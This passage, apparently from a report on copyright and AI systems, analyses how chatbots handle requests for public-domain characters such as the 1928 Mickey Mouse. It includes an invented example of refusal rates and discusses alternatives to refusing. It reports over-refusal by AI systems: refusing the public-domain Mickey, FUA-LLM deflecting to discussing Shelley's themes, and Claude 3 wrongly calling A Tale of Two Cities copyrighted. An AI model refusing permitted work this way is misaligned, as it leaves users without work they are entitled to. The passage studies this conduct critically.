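The final check may be the weakest part, since image generators tend to produce better-known designs and current detectors make many mistakes. In the invented example of 100 requests for the 1928 Mickey, one attempt each gave 21 users the right picture, 8 the protected version and 71 a refusal. If the system redrew blocked pictures up to twice, and each attempt had the same chances, about 46 users would get the right picture and 36 a refusal. But 18 would get the protected version, up from 8, so redrawing is worth doing only with a better check.

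### Alternatives to refusing

Most people who ask for Mickey Mouse don't name a year. A system could draw the public-domain version and tell the user, for example, "This follows *Steamboat Willie* (1928). Later designs may still be under copyright." The user gets a picture straight away and learns why it looks old-fashioned. Someone who wanted the modern Mickey will be disappointed, but no more than they would be by a refusal.

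Asking which version the user means is better when the answer would greatly change the result, as with Milne's Pooh and Disney's. But it is a nuisance for simple requests, and many users won't know which features belong to which version. It also doesn't work when a program sends the request and nobody is there to answer.

Offering an original character instead is sensible for Elsa, but it is still an over-refusal for the 1928 Mickey. FUA-LLM's offer to discuss Shelley's themes is also an over-refusal, and a tester who counted only explicit refusals could miss it.

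When a chatbot draws the public-domain version of a character and tells the user it is free to use, the main objection is that the company is giving a legal judgement. A designer might print 5,000 posters because a chatbot told her that the gloved Mickey was free to use, and then receive a letter from Disney about its trademarks. If she sells the posters abroad, the chatbot's answer about copyright may also be wrong.

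But a refusal that cites copyright is also a legal judgement, and it can be wrong, as when Claude 3 called *A Tale of Two Cities* copyrighted. A mistaken assurance that a work is free to use is more likely to lead to a legal claim than a mistaken refusal is.

The company can reduce that risk by giving the user facts to check instead of a promise. It could name the films the drawing is based on and give their dates. It could also say that the films are in the public domain in the United States, but that trademark law and other countries' rules may still apply. The designer would then know what to ask a lawyer before printing anything.
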